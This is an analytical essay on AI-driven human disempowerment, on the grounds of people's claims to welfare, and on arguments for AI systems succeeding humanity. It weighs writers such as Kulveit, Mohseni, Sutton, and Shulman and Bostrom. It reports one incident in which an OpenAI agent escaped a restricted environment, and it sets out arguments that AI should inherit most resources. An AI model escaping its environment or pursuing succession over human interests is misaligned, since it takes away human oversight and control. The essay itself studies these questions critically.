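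Governments could drift for the reasons in the table above. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might draft laws too complicated for people to understand without its help. Citizens would still vote, but the politicians they elected would rely on AI to tell them what the law was and how to change it.

Each kind of drift can make the others worse. A company that replaces its workers has more money for lobbying and advertising, which can bring looser rules and a friendlier public and so make it easier to replace more workers. Remedies can also backfire. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, those people rely on it for income after it has stopped needing their taxes.

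*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is weak because people would still have votes and jobs in the early stages, and might use them to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues say this loss of power could plausibly end in human extinction. That is the least secure part of their argument, because a population with no influence dies out only if something also takes the land, food or energy it lives on.

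One reader of Drago and Laine's essays objected that people were more likely to lose control through a coup, propaganda or lobbying than through economic weakness. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying get much easier once people have no economic role, but agreed that propaganda is a separate problem, which their essays mention only in passing. Their answer is most convincing for coups, because someone who wants to seize a country today has to persuade thousands of soldiers to help.

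### Owning without working

People who do no work might keep their influence by owning capital. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) describes the hope that humanity would become "a rentier class" living off AI's output. He doubts this would last, citing the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages.

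The British aristocracy lost power slowly. Landowners still filled most cabinets in the late nineteenth century, after cheap American grain had begun to cut their rents, and the House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911. TLIO's *The UK's 50 biggest landowners revealed* repeats an estimate from *Country Life* magazine that aristocrats still own a third of Britain. IPPR's *Owning the Future* says that the value of land in the UK has more than quintupled since 1995.

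British aristocrats lost the power to govern but kept much of their wealth. They were lucky that the factory owners who replaced them wanted courts that protected property, because the same courts protected country estates. The owners of AI companies might want such courts too, as long as they still had to do business with one another. A reader of Millidge's essay notes that the aristocracy could in theory have tried to stop the industrial revolution. Many aristocrats had coal under their land, though, and profited from it.

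Japan's samurai lost more, and faster. They were hereditary warriors who had received stipends through two and a half centuries of peace, though many worked as officials. A new government took power in 1868 and began conscripting commoners in 1873. The stipends had been taking up about a third of its revenue, and in 1876 its leaders, who were mostly samurai themselves, replaced them with bonds that paid most samurai much less. Some samurai rebelled the next year, and the conscripts defeated them.

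The samurai depended on payments promised by a government that had found other soldiers, whereas aristocrats owned land that other people wanted to use. So ownership is safer than a promise, but it helps only those who own something. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses Laine's argument that after AI takes over all work, including starting companies, everybody's capital will grow at the same rate. If it grew a thousandfold, someone with $1,000 would become a millionaire and someone with $1 million a billionaire, but someone with nothing would still have nothing. The poorer half of the world's population owns about 2% of the world's wealth.

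### Old institutions

Laws and elections often last longer than the conditions that produced them. Governments don't need pensioners as workers or soldiers, for example, but still compete hard for their votes. However, younger people staff the courts and the police, and they support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old. Pensioners therefore show that a group can keep power without being useful when useful people uphold the rules, but not what would happen if nobody were useful.

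Ancient Rome is a longer test. From 167 BC, money from conquered territories allowed the Roman Republic to stop collecting its direct tax on citizens. Citizens kept electing their leaders for about another 180 years. But Rome still needed them as soldiers, and the Republic collapsed after its armies became more loyal to their generals than to the state. In AD 14 the emperor Tiberius moved elections from the people to the Senate. After citizens lost their political power, many in the capital continued to receive free grain, a kind of basic income, for centuries, partly because emperors feared riots.

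Institutions may change slowly enough to give people time to prepare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society but expect the transformation to be limited by how fast people and organisations can change. They call existing institutions an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy without people.

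The British aristocracy declined slowly enough to fit this view, but the samurai lost their position within a decade of a change of government. Slow technological change doesn't guarantee slow political change. Even a transition that took twenty years would help voters only if they used the time to secure their rights, and an AI company could use the same period to secure rights for itself.

### AI that acts for people

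AI could also protect people who are not needed. An aligned AI, one that does what people intend, might look after their interests much better than they could. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to represent them in negotiations and politics that move too fast for humans.

Rulers who left all the governing to their servants have sometimes kept their thrones and sometimes lost them. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks left the work to officials called mayors of the palace. In 751 one mayor, Pepin the Short, sent the king to a monastery and took the throne. Japan's shoguns governed in the emperors' name for most of the seven centuries before 1868 and never replaced the imperial family.

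If people could build an aligned AI, the comparison with Pepin would mostly fail, because Pepin wanted to be king and an aligned AI would not. But people would still have to decide whose intentions the AI followed. An AI that loyally served a president would help the president against the voters. Giving every voter an AI would protect them less if the president's AI had a million times as much compute.

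Perfect obedience also has a drawback that people rarely had to consider before. The Romanian soldiers did the most good when they stopped obeying. An AI could be instructed to refuse illegal orders, but somebody would have to decide what counted as illegal, and the person giving the orders might control the AI's training.

### What could take the place of being needed

If usefulness stops protecting people, they will need another source of security. The main proposals are guaranteed incomes, shares in AI or compute, public ownership, and legal limits on what governments may automate.

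Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a small guaranteed income, a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that the cut was legal. But Alaskans could vote, and at the next election they chose a governor who had campaigned for larger dividends. Like the samurai, people with a guaranteed income but no vote could not vote out a government that cut their payments.

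Shares are harder to take away, but people can sell them. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A law could prevent people from selling their shares in compute. But *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) argues that property gives its owners political power only if they can invest it as they choose. A share that nobody can sell or redirect would pay for food without giving anyone much influence. Letting shareholders vote on how the company uses its compute could restore some of that influence.

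Under public ownership, a government would hold AI companies or data centres on everybody's behalf. This would spread the income widely, but it could also give rulers the independence from their people that Drago and Laine fear. If Ross and Andersen are right, oil did the most political harm after governments took control of it. Norway's state owns most of its largest oil company, however, so public ownership can work where voters already control the government.

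All of these arrangements depend on somebody to enforce them, so limits on automating the military and police are especially important. If the law required human soldiers and police officers, a ruler who wanted to cancel everyone's shares would need thousands of people to help. Those people could also enforce the limits on automation. Similar rules could require human judges, or human approval before an AI cut off someone's income.

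A country that kept human soldiers because of such limits might lose a war against one with robots. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that would need international agreement. Drago and Laine prefer to make people useful for longer, by developing AI that helps workers instead of replacing them and by spreading it widely. They also want stronger democratic institutions and better defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. Helping workers would only postpone the problem if AI could eventually do the whole job alone.

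People have the most bargaining power while governments and companies still need them. A union can strike for a share of a company's profits, but not once the company has no workers. Taxpayers and soldiers would likewise lose bargaining power once governments no longer needed their taxes or service, so people would do better to secure rights they can enforce before that happens.

### The statements of November 2026

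In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders and the British prime minister said that people must stay in control of AI. Earlier, EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and said it could happen by accident or design.

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but AI companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they warned people might be unable to control even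 a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding.

The firmest commitment in the statement is that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the statement doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check that companies comply, or say what would happen to one that didn't. The statement does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do, and it suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the statement a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since by OpenAI's own account the company temporarily stopped training and testing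 its strongest models in September, after one of its agents got out of a restricted environment. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept its commitment.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to a parliamentary committee on the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four things on which Burnham wants countries to agree:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
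- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that the institute said in its letter that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. So no country can yet fully meet Burnham's first condition.

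Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, aiming to agree a "Manchester Compact". He also promised to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, publish proposals for international standards, and offer the institute's help to AI companies and other countries. The British government can do all of this alone, but the four conditions depend on other governments and on the companies. The statement sets no limit on AI development and no penalty for companies that refuse to cooperate.

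Both statements are mainly about whether people can control AI, and say little about which people would control it. Burnham says that elected governments should shape AI's future, and OpenAI says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But neither promises people a share of AI's profits or limits how far a government may automate its police and army. Even a government with perfect control of its AI could use it to end its dependence on its citizens.

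## Whether a claim to welfare depends on being useful

People whom nobody needed might lose the power to press their claims to welfare but keep the claims themselves, just as a tenant who can't afford a lawyer still has a right to her deposit but is less likely to get it back. Whether they would keep their claims depends on where such claims come from. Philosophers have traced them to cooperation that benefits everyone, to past contributions, to consent, and to people's capacity to suffer and flourish.

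### Too weak to resist

Two farmers who leave each other's crops alone both eat better than two who raid each other. On the view called justice as mutual advantage, all of justice works this way, as a set of rules that pays everyone who keeps it. This is bad news for anyone with nothing to offer:

1. Someone has duties of justice only towards those whose cooperation leaves them better off.
2. A superintelligence gains nothing from the cooperation of beings who can neither help nor harm it.
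3. If people were needed for nothing and couldn't resist, they would be such beings.
4. A superintelligence would then have no duties of justice towards people.

In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a species living among us that was rational but too weak in body and mind ever to resist us. He thought common humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that they would have no rights and could own nothing. He wrote that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume said this is plainly our position towards animals, and that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards native Americans and had thrown off all restraint.

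Next to a superintelligence, people would be in the position of Hume's creatures, whose problem is weakness. Such creatures might still be very useful, as an ox is, but an ox can't bargain over the terms of its work. People who had lost the power to refuse could therefore be in the same position even while they worked for AI, whereas people who did no work but could still cut off its electricity would not.

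David Gauthier gave the best-known modern version of contractarianism in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that Gauthier derives morality from a bargain among self-interested people. Each person measures what they give up against the most they could have hoped for, and the group settles on the terms that make the largest relative sacrifice as small as possible. Nobody may enter the bargain with gains they made by leaving others worse off.

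This last rule wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence that had already taken their land and wanted no agreement with them. The reason for the rule is that people won't keep an agreement that began with a robbery, and such a superintelligence wouldn't care whether they would keep one. Gauthier accepted what his theory implied for human beings who can't contribute. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, quotes Gauthier's statement that animals, the unborn and people disabled from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

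Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out what people could get from such a bargain. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

share of resources people need < share of output the AI would lose without their help + share of output they could cost it in a conflict

Suppose people need 10% of all resources. If an AI would lose 8% of its output without their work and another 4% in a conflict with them, both sides can gain from a deal, because the AI would lose more than the 10% it leaves them. If the AI stops needing their work and grows until the same conflict would destroy only 0.1% of its output, it no longer gains from that deal. Technology may shrink the share that people need, but an AI with nothing to gain or fear from people has no selfish reason to leave them even that.

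Only the AI's care for people could then keep them as well off as before. If the AI gives up nine units of whatever it wants by leaving people their share, and that share is worth one unit to them, it will leave them the share only if their welfare has at least 90% of the weight in its decisions. The exact figure depends on how one measures the units. If the AI always wants more and keeps getting better at using resources, the required weight approaches 100%. Mohseni grants that an AI whose goals could be satisfied would not need to care as much, and that one that wanted nothing people had might simply leave them alone.

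An AI can have selfish reasons to limit what it takes from people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI that is stronger than people and wants what they make, but takes only part of it, because people who expected to lose everything would produce just enough to live on. This protects people only while they make something the AI wants.

Hume also thought justice would be pointless if everybody had more than enough of everything, since nobody would bother to call anything their own. Superintelligence might give people that kind of plenty. But an AI that could find a use for every acre would never have enough, so people would need property rights against it and would be too weak to claim them.

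### Sesha's claim

*Beyond the Social Contract* (Nussbaum, 2003) describes Sesha Kittay, a woman in her late twenties who loved music and pretty dresses and hugged her parents. She would never walk, talk or read, and other people had to wash, dress and feed her. Under a theory that limits justice to those who gain from cooperating, Sesha would have no claim to this care as a matter of justice. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks Sesha plainly has such a claim, and concludes that something is wrong with the theory.

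Nussbaum mainly criticizes John Rawls, the most influential modern social contract theorist, who was much less hard-headed than Gauthier. Rawls's contractors choose principles without knowing their class, race or sex, but they know that their abilities fall within the normal range. Rawls left severe disability for lawmakers to handle later. Nussbaum objects that this makes Sesha's care a matter of charity. Rawls admitted that his theory "may fail" on disability.

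Defenders of mutual advantage have tried several ways of including people like Sesha. One is to point out that many disabled people work perfectly well once a building has ramps. Nussbaum agrees, but says that some people could never work and that the changes can cost more than the extra work brings in. Changes of this kind also would not make people useful to a superintelligence.

Another reply is that anyone might have an accident, so everyone has a reason to pay into an insurance scheme that looks after disabled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who know they are healthy would have no selfish reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. A superintelligence would have even less reason to join, because it runs no risk of becoming human.

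Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, explains a game that the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf based on a similar idea. In each round, a player who has produced something decides how much to share with a partner. Some partners can refuse a stingy offer and destroy the goods, while others are helpless. The players change roles at random, and they punish anyone who has failed to share equally with a partner in good standing. Since everyone is sometimes helpless, everyone can do better under a rule of sharing with the helpless than under a rule of ignoring them. Even a player who only ever shared with helpless partners would gain from the rule if they were helpless themselves more than about 29% of the time.

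Eriksson objects that the producers could do even better by leaving out anyone who will always be helpless. Suppose eight people take turns baking 100 loaves, and two others can never bake. The bakers get 10 loaves each if they share with everyone and 12.5 if they exclude the two. They have a selfish reason to feed a baker with a broken arm, who will bake again, but none to feed Sesha. People whom AI had permanently surpassed would be in her position, and an AI could easily tell who they were.

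In *Justice through Trust*, Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. Eriksson doubts that this contribution is worth the cost of their care, since able-bodied people can be trusting too. An AI might value people's trust while they could still resist it, but would have little use for that trust once they no longer could.

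A reply by the philosopher Andrew Cohen could work even for people who had nothing to offer. In his example, Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she agrees that his dog, Rosko, counts for his own sake. Rosko then has a claim on Jane without having done anything for her. Likewise, an AI that cared about people could refuse to work with other AIs that needed it unless they treated people decently. But this would protect only the people that AI cared about, and only while the other AIs needed it.

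These replies show at most that selfish bargainers could protect people who can't contribute. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes that possibility from a guarantee, and only a guarantee would answer Nussbaum. If Sesha's claim to welfare doesn't depend on what she can offer, then other people wouldn't lose theirs when AI took their work.

A follower of Hume could still say that we owe Sesha humanity rather than justice. Sugden argues that this distinction matters less than it seems to. Hume held that a rich man has a moral obligation to share his surplus with people in need, and in his day the law required British parishes to support the destitute. Sugden also shows how such help can become part of a mutual arrangement. Before the welfare state, some British workers took up a collection whenever one of them fell ill. The rule "everyone who is well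 must give" could easily become "everyone who is well must give if they can", which includes people who could never give anything.

For Hume, humane treatment comes from sympathy, which a superintelligence might not have. Its owners presumably would have sympathy, so the argument from mutual advantage wouldn't excuse them for neglecting everyone else.

### What the builders are owed

Many people feel that humanity has already earned a share of what AI produces, even after human work is no longer needed. People who help to make something deserve a share of what it yields, and AI exists because people designed the chips, wrote the text on which companies trained the models, and worked out the mathematics behind both.

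How long this claim lasts depends on why contributors deserve anything. Hume thought people should keep what they make, and pass it on to their children, because this encourages useful work. That reason would no longer apply if humans stopped being useful, since there is no point in encouraging work that nobody needs.

But a contribution can also create a debt, and debts don't lapse when the creditor stops being useful. A bank still owes its depositors their money after they stop making deposits. Even Gauthier exempted the old from his hard line because they "have paid for their benefits by earlier productive activity", in a passage Nussbaum quotes. On this view, a retired chip engineer's claim doesn't change when AI takes over chip design.

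The engineer's employer could reply that it has already paid the engineer, and that builders who have been paid their wages can't also demand a share of the rent. The claim to a share is stronger for people who received nothing, such as most of those whose writing ended up in training data, but working out what they are owed is difficult. Suppose a billion people wrote the text for a model worth $1 trillion. The model would be just as good if any one of them had written nothing, but it couldn't exist if none of them had written anything. If the company pays each person for the difference their own writing made, it owes almost nothing to anybody. If it divides the $1 trillion equally, each person gets $1,000, whether they wrote one restaurant review or half an encyclopedia.

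Paying people according to their contribution would therefore mean very unequal payments, and people couldn't easily agree on the amounts. Mathematicians already dispute who deserves credit for single proofs. National schemes would also miss many contributors. A dividend for Americans alone, for example, would exclude the Taiwanese technicians who made the chips. Eriksson cites Robert Goodin's point that people in other countries contribute to a nation's wealth through chains of production, while some of its own citizens, such as small children, contribute nothing.

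Sesha built nothing, and neither will a child born after AI has taken over all the work. The child might inherit a claim from her parents, but then the children of the biggest contributors would inherit the most. Equal shares are easier to defend for knowledge that people built up over thousands of years. Nobody can trace Euclid's heirs, for example, so one could say geometry belongs to everyone. That would give Sesha and the child a share, but as members of humanity rather than as contributors. Anyone who argues this way must also explain why AI systems, which learned the same geometry, aren't heirs too.

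### A girl in Azerbaijan

Somebody who has contributed nothing to AI can still be in danger from it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, mention a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If superintelligence might kill everyone, she bears her share of the risk, and they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. The argument from consent goes a step further:

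1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious danger on terms they could not reasonably accept.
2. Building superintelligence exposes everyone alive to a serious danger.
3. Its builders must therefore offer terms that everyone alive could reasonably accept.
4. Nobody could reasonably accept a risk of death in exchange for nothing.

The girl's claim comes from what other people did to her, so she would still have it even if nobody ever needed her for anything.

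Bostrom and colleagues propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, particularly when the harm would be death, since the dead can't be compensated. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million. By that standard, a 1% chance of death calls for $130,000, and paying that to eight billion people would take about nine times what the world produces in a year. Even at the lower figures used by governments in poorer countries, AI companies couldn't pay in advance. The money would have to come from superintelligence, so the girl would get it only if she survived.

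If she did, the money might not be hard to find. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold from its size in 2017, or about six doublings, 5% of it would give everyone alive $40,000 a year. They say it would matter most that an owner that rich gave something rather than nothing, and it might matter little whether she gave 1% or 0.1%. This makes it harder to excuse leaving anyone out, though the low cost wouldn't motivate an owner who doesn't care.

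Philosophers usually ask what people could reasonably accept, because nobody can ask eight billion people to sign a contract, and nothing would go ahead if each of them had a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. He is right that it can't bind the girl as a signature would, but it can still show that an offer is unfair. In this argument the limits apply to the builders, who can be bound by them without her signature.

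Delay also harms people who haven't consented to it. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence could cure might reasonably prefer to take the risk, and Bostrom and colleagues argue that people alive today have reason to want quick progress. No pace would suit everyone, so the terms matter more, because a guaranteed share of the benefits could make the same pace acceptable to more people.

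In repeated surveys, Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI, while people in much of Asia tend to be more enthusiastic. Someone worried about AI might still accept the risk for a large enough share of the benefits, but the people building AI can't claim that everyone has already agreed to take that risk.

For now, building superintelligence also requires people's cooperation. They approve the power lines and staff the chip factories, and could ask for something in return. In 1965 Jeanne Calment, aged 90, agreed to sell her flat in Arles to a lawyer for 2,500 francs a month until she died. She lived to 122, outliving the lawyer, and his family had to keep paying her. Calment had nothing left to offer them, but her claim still held because she had already sold the flat.

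People who helped to build superintelligence in exchange for a promised income would have a similar claim, but they would have more trouble collecting it. French courts could hold the lawyer's family to the contract, whereas Mohseni points out that whoever is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once they are stronger. He recommends finding ways to commit AI to future terms while people can still stop the transition. Breaking the promise later would be wrong, but that would do little to help the people who had relied on it.

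### Dignity and price

Immanuel Kant distinguished between things that have a price, which can be replaced by something of equal value, and things that have a dignity, which have no equivalent. An hour of bookkeeping has a price, which falls when a cheaper bookkeeper is available. If the bookkeeper herself has a dignity, it doesn't fall with that price, and a machine that keeps better books is no reason to care less about whether she is in pain.

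Kant based human dignity on the capacity for moral reasoning. Nussbaum objects that this leaves out animals and people who can't reason morally, such as Sesha. Kant's view might also seem to imply that a superintelligence would matter more than we do, because it would reason better. Kant could reply that everyone who has the capacity counts fully, however well they use it. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some beings could nevertheless have a higher standing than humans.

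Any being that can fare well or badly has interests that count for its own sake. People who produce nothing can still fare well or badly, so their interests count too.

People can be entitled to care even if they have never worked and never will. Sesha was, and we don't think pain relief is optional for a baby with a fatal illness. Someone who thinks a claim to welfare depends on usefulness could say that we look after babies because they will work one day and retired people because they already have, but that doesn't explain these two cases.

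These people would have claims even if nobody useful loved them. If a baby's whole family has died, we still think she has a claim to be fed, and most of us think that strangers now have a greater duty to feed her.

A sceptic might say that our feelings about orphans evolved in small groups, where an orphan was usually a relative, and that an AI wouldn't share them. That may well be true, but explaining why we have these feelings doesn't show that they are mistaken, and a thief who feels no guilt still has a duty to return the money. However, having a duty doesn't guarantee a motive to fulfil it, and this argument didn't protect the horses that tractors replaced.

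This ground is also a better guide to who counts than to how much they should get. It supports helping people according to what they need to live well, so Sesha would get more than a healthy adult. It doesn't by itself entitle everyone to an equal share of what AI produces.

### Who comes first

A claim can require others to take someone's interests into account (inclusion) or to put those interests ahead of other people's (priority). A lifeguard should try to save any swimmer in trouble, but if she has promised a father to watch his son, she has a special duty to the boy, even though his life isn't worth more than the other swimmers' lives.

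| Ground of the claim | If people are needed for nothing and can't resist | Who has the claim | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual advantage | Lapses | Those who can help or harm | Neither inclusion nor priority |
| Contribution | Remains until someone pays the debt | Contributors, and perhaps their heirs | Priority for creditors |
| Consent | Remains | Everyone exposed to the risk, and anyone with a promise | Priority for them over people and AIs with no such claim |
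| Moral status | Remains | Every being that can fare well or badly | Inclusion |

Moral status gives people a claim to welfare that they keep even if machines work better than they do. This is the strongest ground for including people, but a weak one for putting them first, because horses and chickens have that kind of claim too, and some AI systems might. Anyone who wants to put human welfare first on this ground would have to show that human interests count for more.

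Contribution and consent support priority only for particular people. The builders of superintelligence would owe something to everyone they had endangered, and they should pay it before spending the proceeds on beings to whom they owed nothing. They would owe it to nearly everyone who could read about the subject today, including the girl in Azerbaijan once she is old enough to read about it. A child born in 2100, after the danger had passed, would have taken no risk and built nothing. She might inherit what the builders had paid her parents, but if her parents had spent it, she would have the same kind of claim as Sesha.

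## Whether humans should be preferred to AI successors

People born in 2100 might have to share the world with many AI systems. If some of these systems can fare well or badly, they have moral status too, and someone has to decide how land and energy should be divided between them and people. Some writers think AI should eventually get nearly all of both. They favour succession, in which AI systems replace humanity as the main inhabitants or rulers of the future.

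### Children of our minds

Moravec expected robots to surpass people and was cheerful about it because he thought of them as family, and parents generally hope their children will outdo them. The Social Science Research Council's description of his book *Robot* quotes his view that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values" and so can be viewed as "children of our minds".

Some people might join the machines. In Moravec's forecast, anyone who wants to exceed human limits gives up their vote, their pension and the right to live on Earth, and receives enough money to set up a home in space. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a recent Silicon Valley dinner. According to one guest's paraphrase, the host congratulated everyone on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

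The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that hostility to AI successors is a mistake. He compares them to descendants who settle in space. People on Earth and people in space might each favour their own side once both groups exist, but Hanson says that before then, evolution can't have given us a general reason to oppose one kind of descendant. He thinks AIs are also our descendants, except that they will spread through the range of possible minds rather than through space.

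Comparing AI successors to human descendants assumes that AIs would be our children, which is what the comparison needs to show. Human space settlers would be our biological descendants, whereas AIs inherit our ideas but not our genes. Inheriting ideas doesn't make them our children, just as someone who buys a dead couple's house and reads their books doesn't become the couple's child. Calling AIs our children would be more natural if they shared our goals and values, but developers can't yet ensure that they do.

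Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found the field of reinforcement learning, thinks succession is coming whether people like it or not. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), he gives four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
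4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or AI-enhanced people, will inevitably take over. Even if this prediction were certain, it would not make succession good. For example, people pay doctors to delay old age even though it has so far been inevitable.

Sutton welcomes succession for different reasons. He says that from "the point of view of the universe", designed minds are the fourth great stage after stars, planets and life, and that people should be proud of starting it. He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring, and warns against feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good" for the world. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also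 argues that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical.

He may well be right about slavery, but freeing AIs doesn't require giving them control. Patel raised the more basic problem that kinship doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The Nazis were human, and few people would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis because they were related to us. Patel suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether everyone agrees on any values, but he said that change should be voluntary. That is a large concession, because it would allow people to refuse succession.

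### More welfare from the same resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss an argument that applies whether or not AIs are anyone's children. Some digital minds might be far better than people at turning resources into well-being. They call such a mind a super-beneficiary. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar being, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible.

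Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could do better than people, including these:

- **Cheaper living.** If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.
- **Speed.** A digital mind might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, though it would need more hardware to do so.
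- **Stronger pleasures.** A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made pain more intense than pleasure, and designers wouldn't have to.
- **Easy wishes.** A designer could build a mind whose greatest wish was for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars.

The utilitarian argument for succession then goes as follows:

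1. Some digital minds will be conscious, or will have welfare for some other reason.
2. They will get far more welfare than people from the same resources.
3. We can compare the welfare of different beings and add it up.
4. We should bring about the largest total.
5. We should therefore give digital minds all the resources, except any that people need in order to be useful to them.

Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian who already shared the world with super-beneficiaries would have to "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful", though they don't endorse that conclusion.

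The second premise is fairly safe because only one of the nine routes has to work. Adding up welfare is harder. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the minds' choices alone don't settle how much one mind's wishes should count against another's. Giving every mind equal weight would make a digital thermostat count as much as a person. And if small, simple minds produce the most welfare for the resources they use, insects may already matter more than humanity does. Anyone unwilling to hand the world's farmland to ants should hesitate to hand it to AI on the same grounds, unless they have reason to think ants feel very little.

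A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh us. One mind might gain more than a person could, or many ordinary minds might gain more between them. Most people would send the only lifeboat to ten swimmers rather than one, but few would let a swimmer drown to make a blissful passenger even more blissful. The argument from numbers is therefore more persuasive, because it requires only that each digital mind counts as much as a person. Its difficulty is that a thousand exact copies having the same experience might count as only one person.

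The number of digital minds can be a problem even for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose a government has $80 trillion a year for a basic income and pays $10,000 to each of eight billion people. If digital minds have an equal claim and copy themselves until there are eight trillion of them, everyone gets about $10, which might be enough for a digital mind to live well but not enough for a human to survive. If digital minds also had equal votes, they could outvote humans in every election.

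### "It's a human being"

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought the universe has no point of view from which people could be important or unimportant. In his view, people are important to other people. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

Critics call it speciesism to prefer humans just because they are human. *Science and Speciesism* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who made the term popular and defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species. On this view, being human is no better a reason for preferring someone than being white.

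Williams answered that preferring humans works differently from racism. Racists who had to defend themselves usually made false claims about intelligence or character, because race alone didn't sound like a reason even to them. But "it's a human being" does sound like a reason, and people don't usually feel the need to add anything. Williams admitted that this might only show how deep the prejudice goes. He also asked why Singer's preferred qualities, such as self-awareness and rationality, should count instead. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, because we also value human beings.

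Williams then imagined aliens who were kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They had found that too much attachment to one's own species caused trouble, so they proposed to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture. He expected some people to collaborate and others to organise under the banner "Defend humanity". He thought the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea we already have but seldom need to mention, since no other species on Earth can argue with us.

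A well-meaning superintelligence would be very like these aliens. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's answer to Williams: ignore the tribal instinct and say "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer would accept the removal of our species if a fair and well-informed judge found no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. That condition would be very hard to meet, because a superintelligence with a galaxy to settle could nearly always find an alternative to removing the people on one planet.

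Another critic, Julian Savulescu, objects that species is arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes and who can breed with whom. He asks us to suppose that half the people we know turned out to be made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much. Grau replies that we would still call them human, because in ordinary use the word doesn't refer to a genetic code. This is a good defence of Williams, but if silicon neighbours who share our lives are human enough to deserve loyalty, some AI successors might be too.

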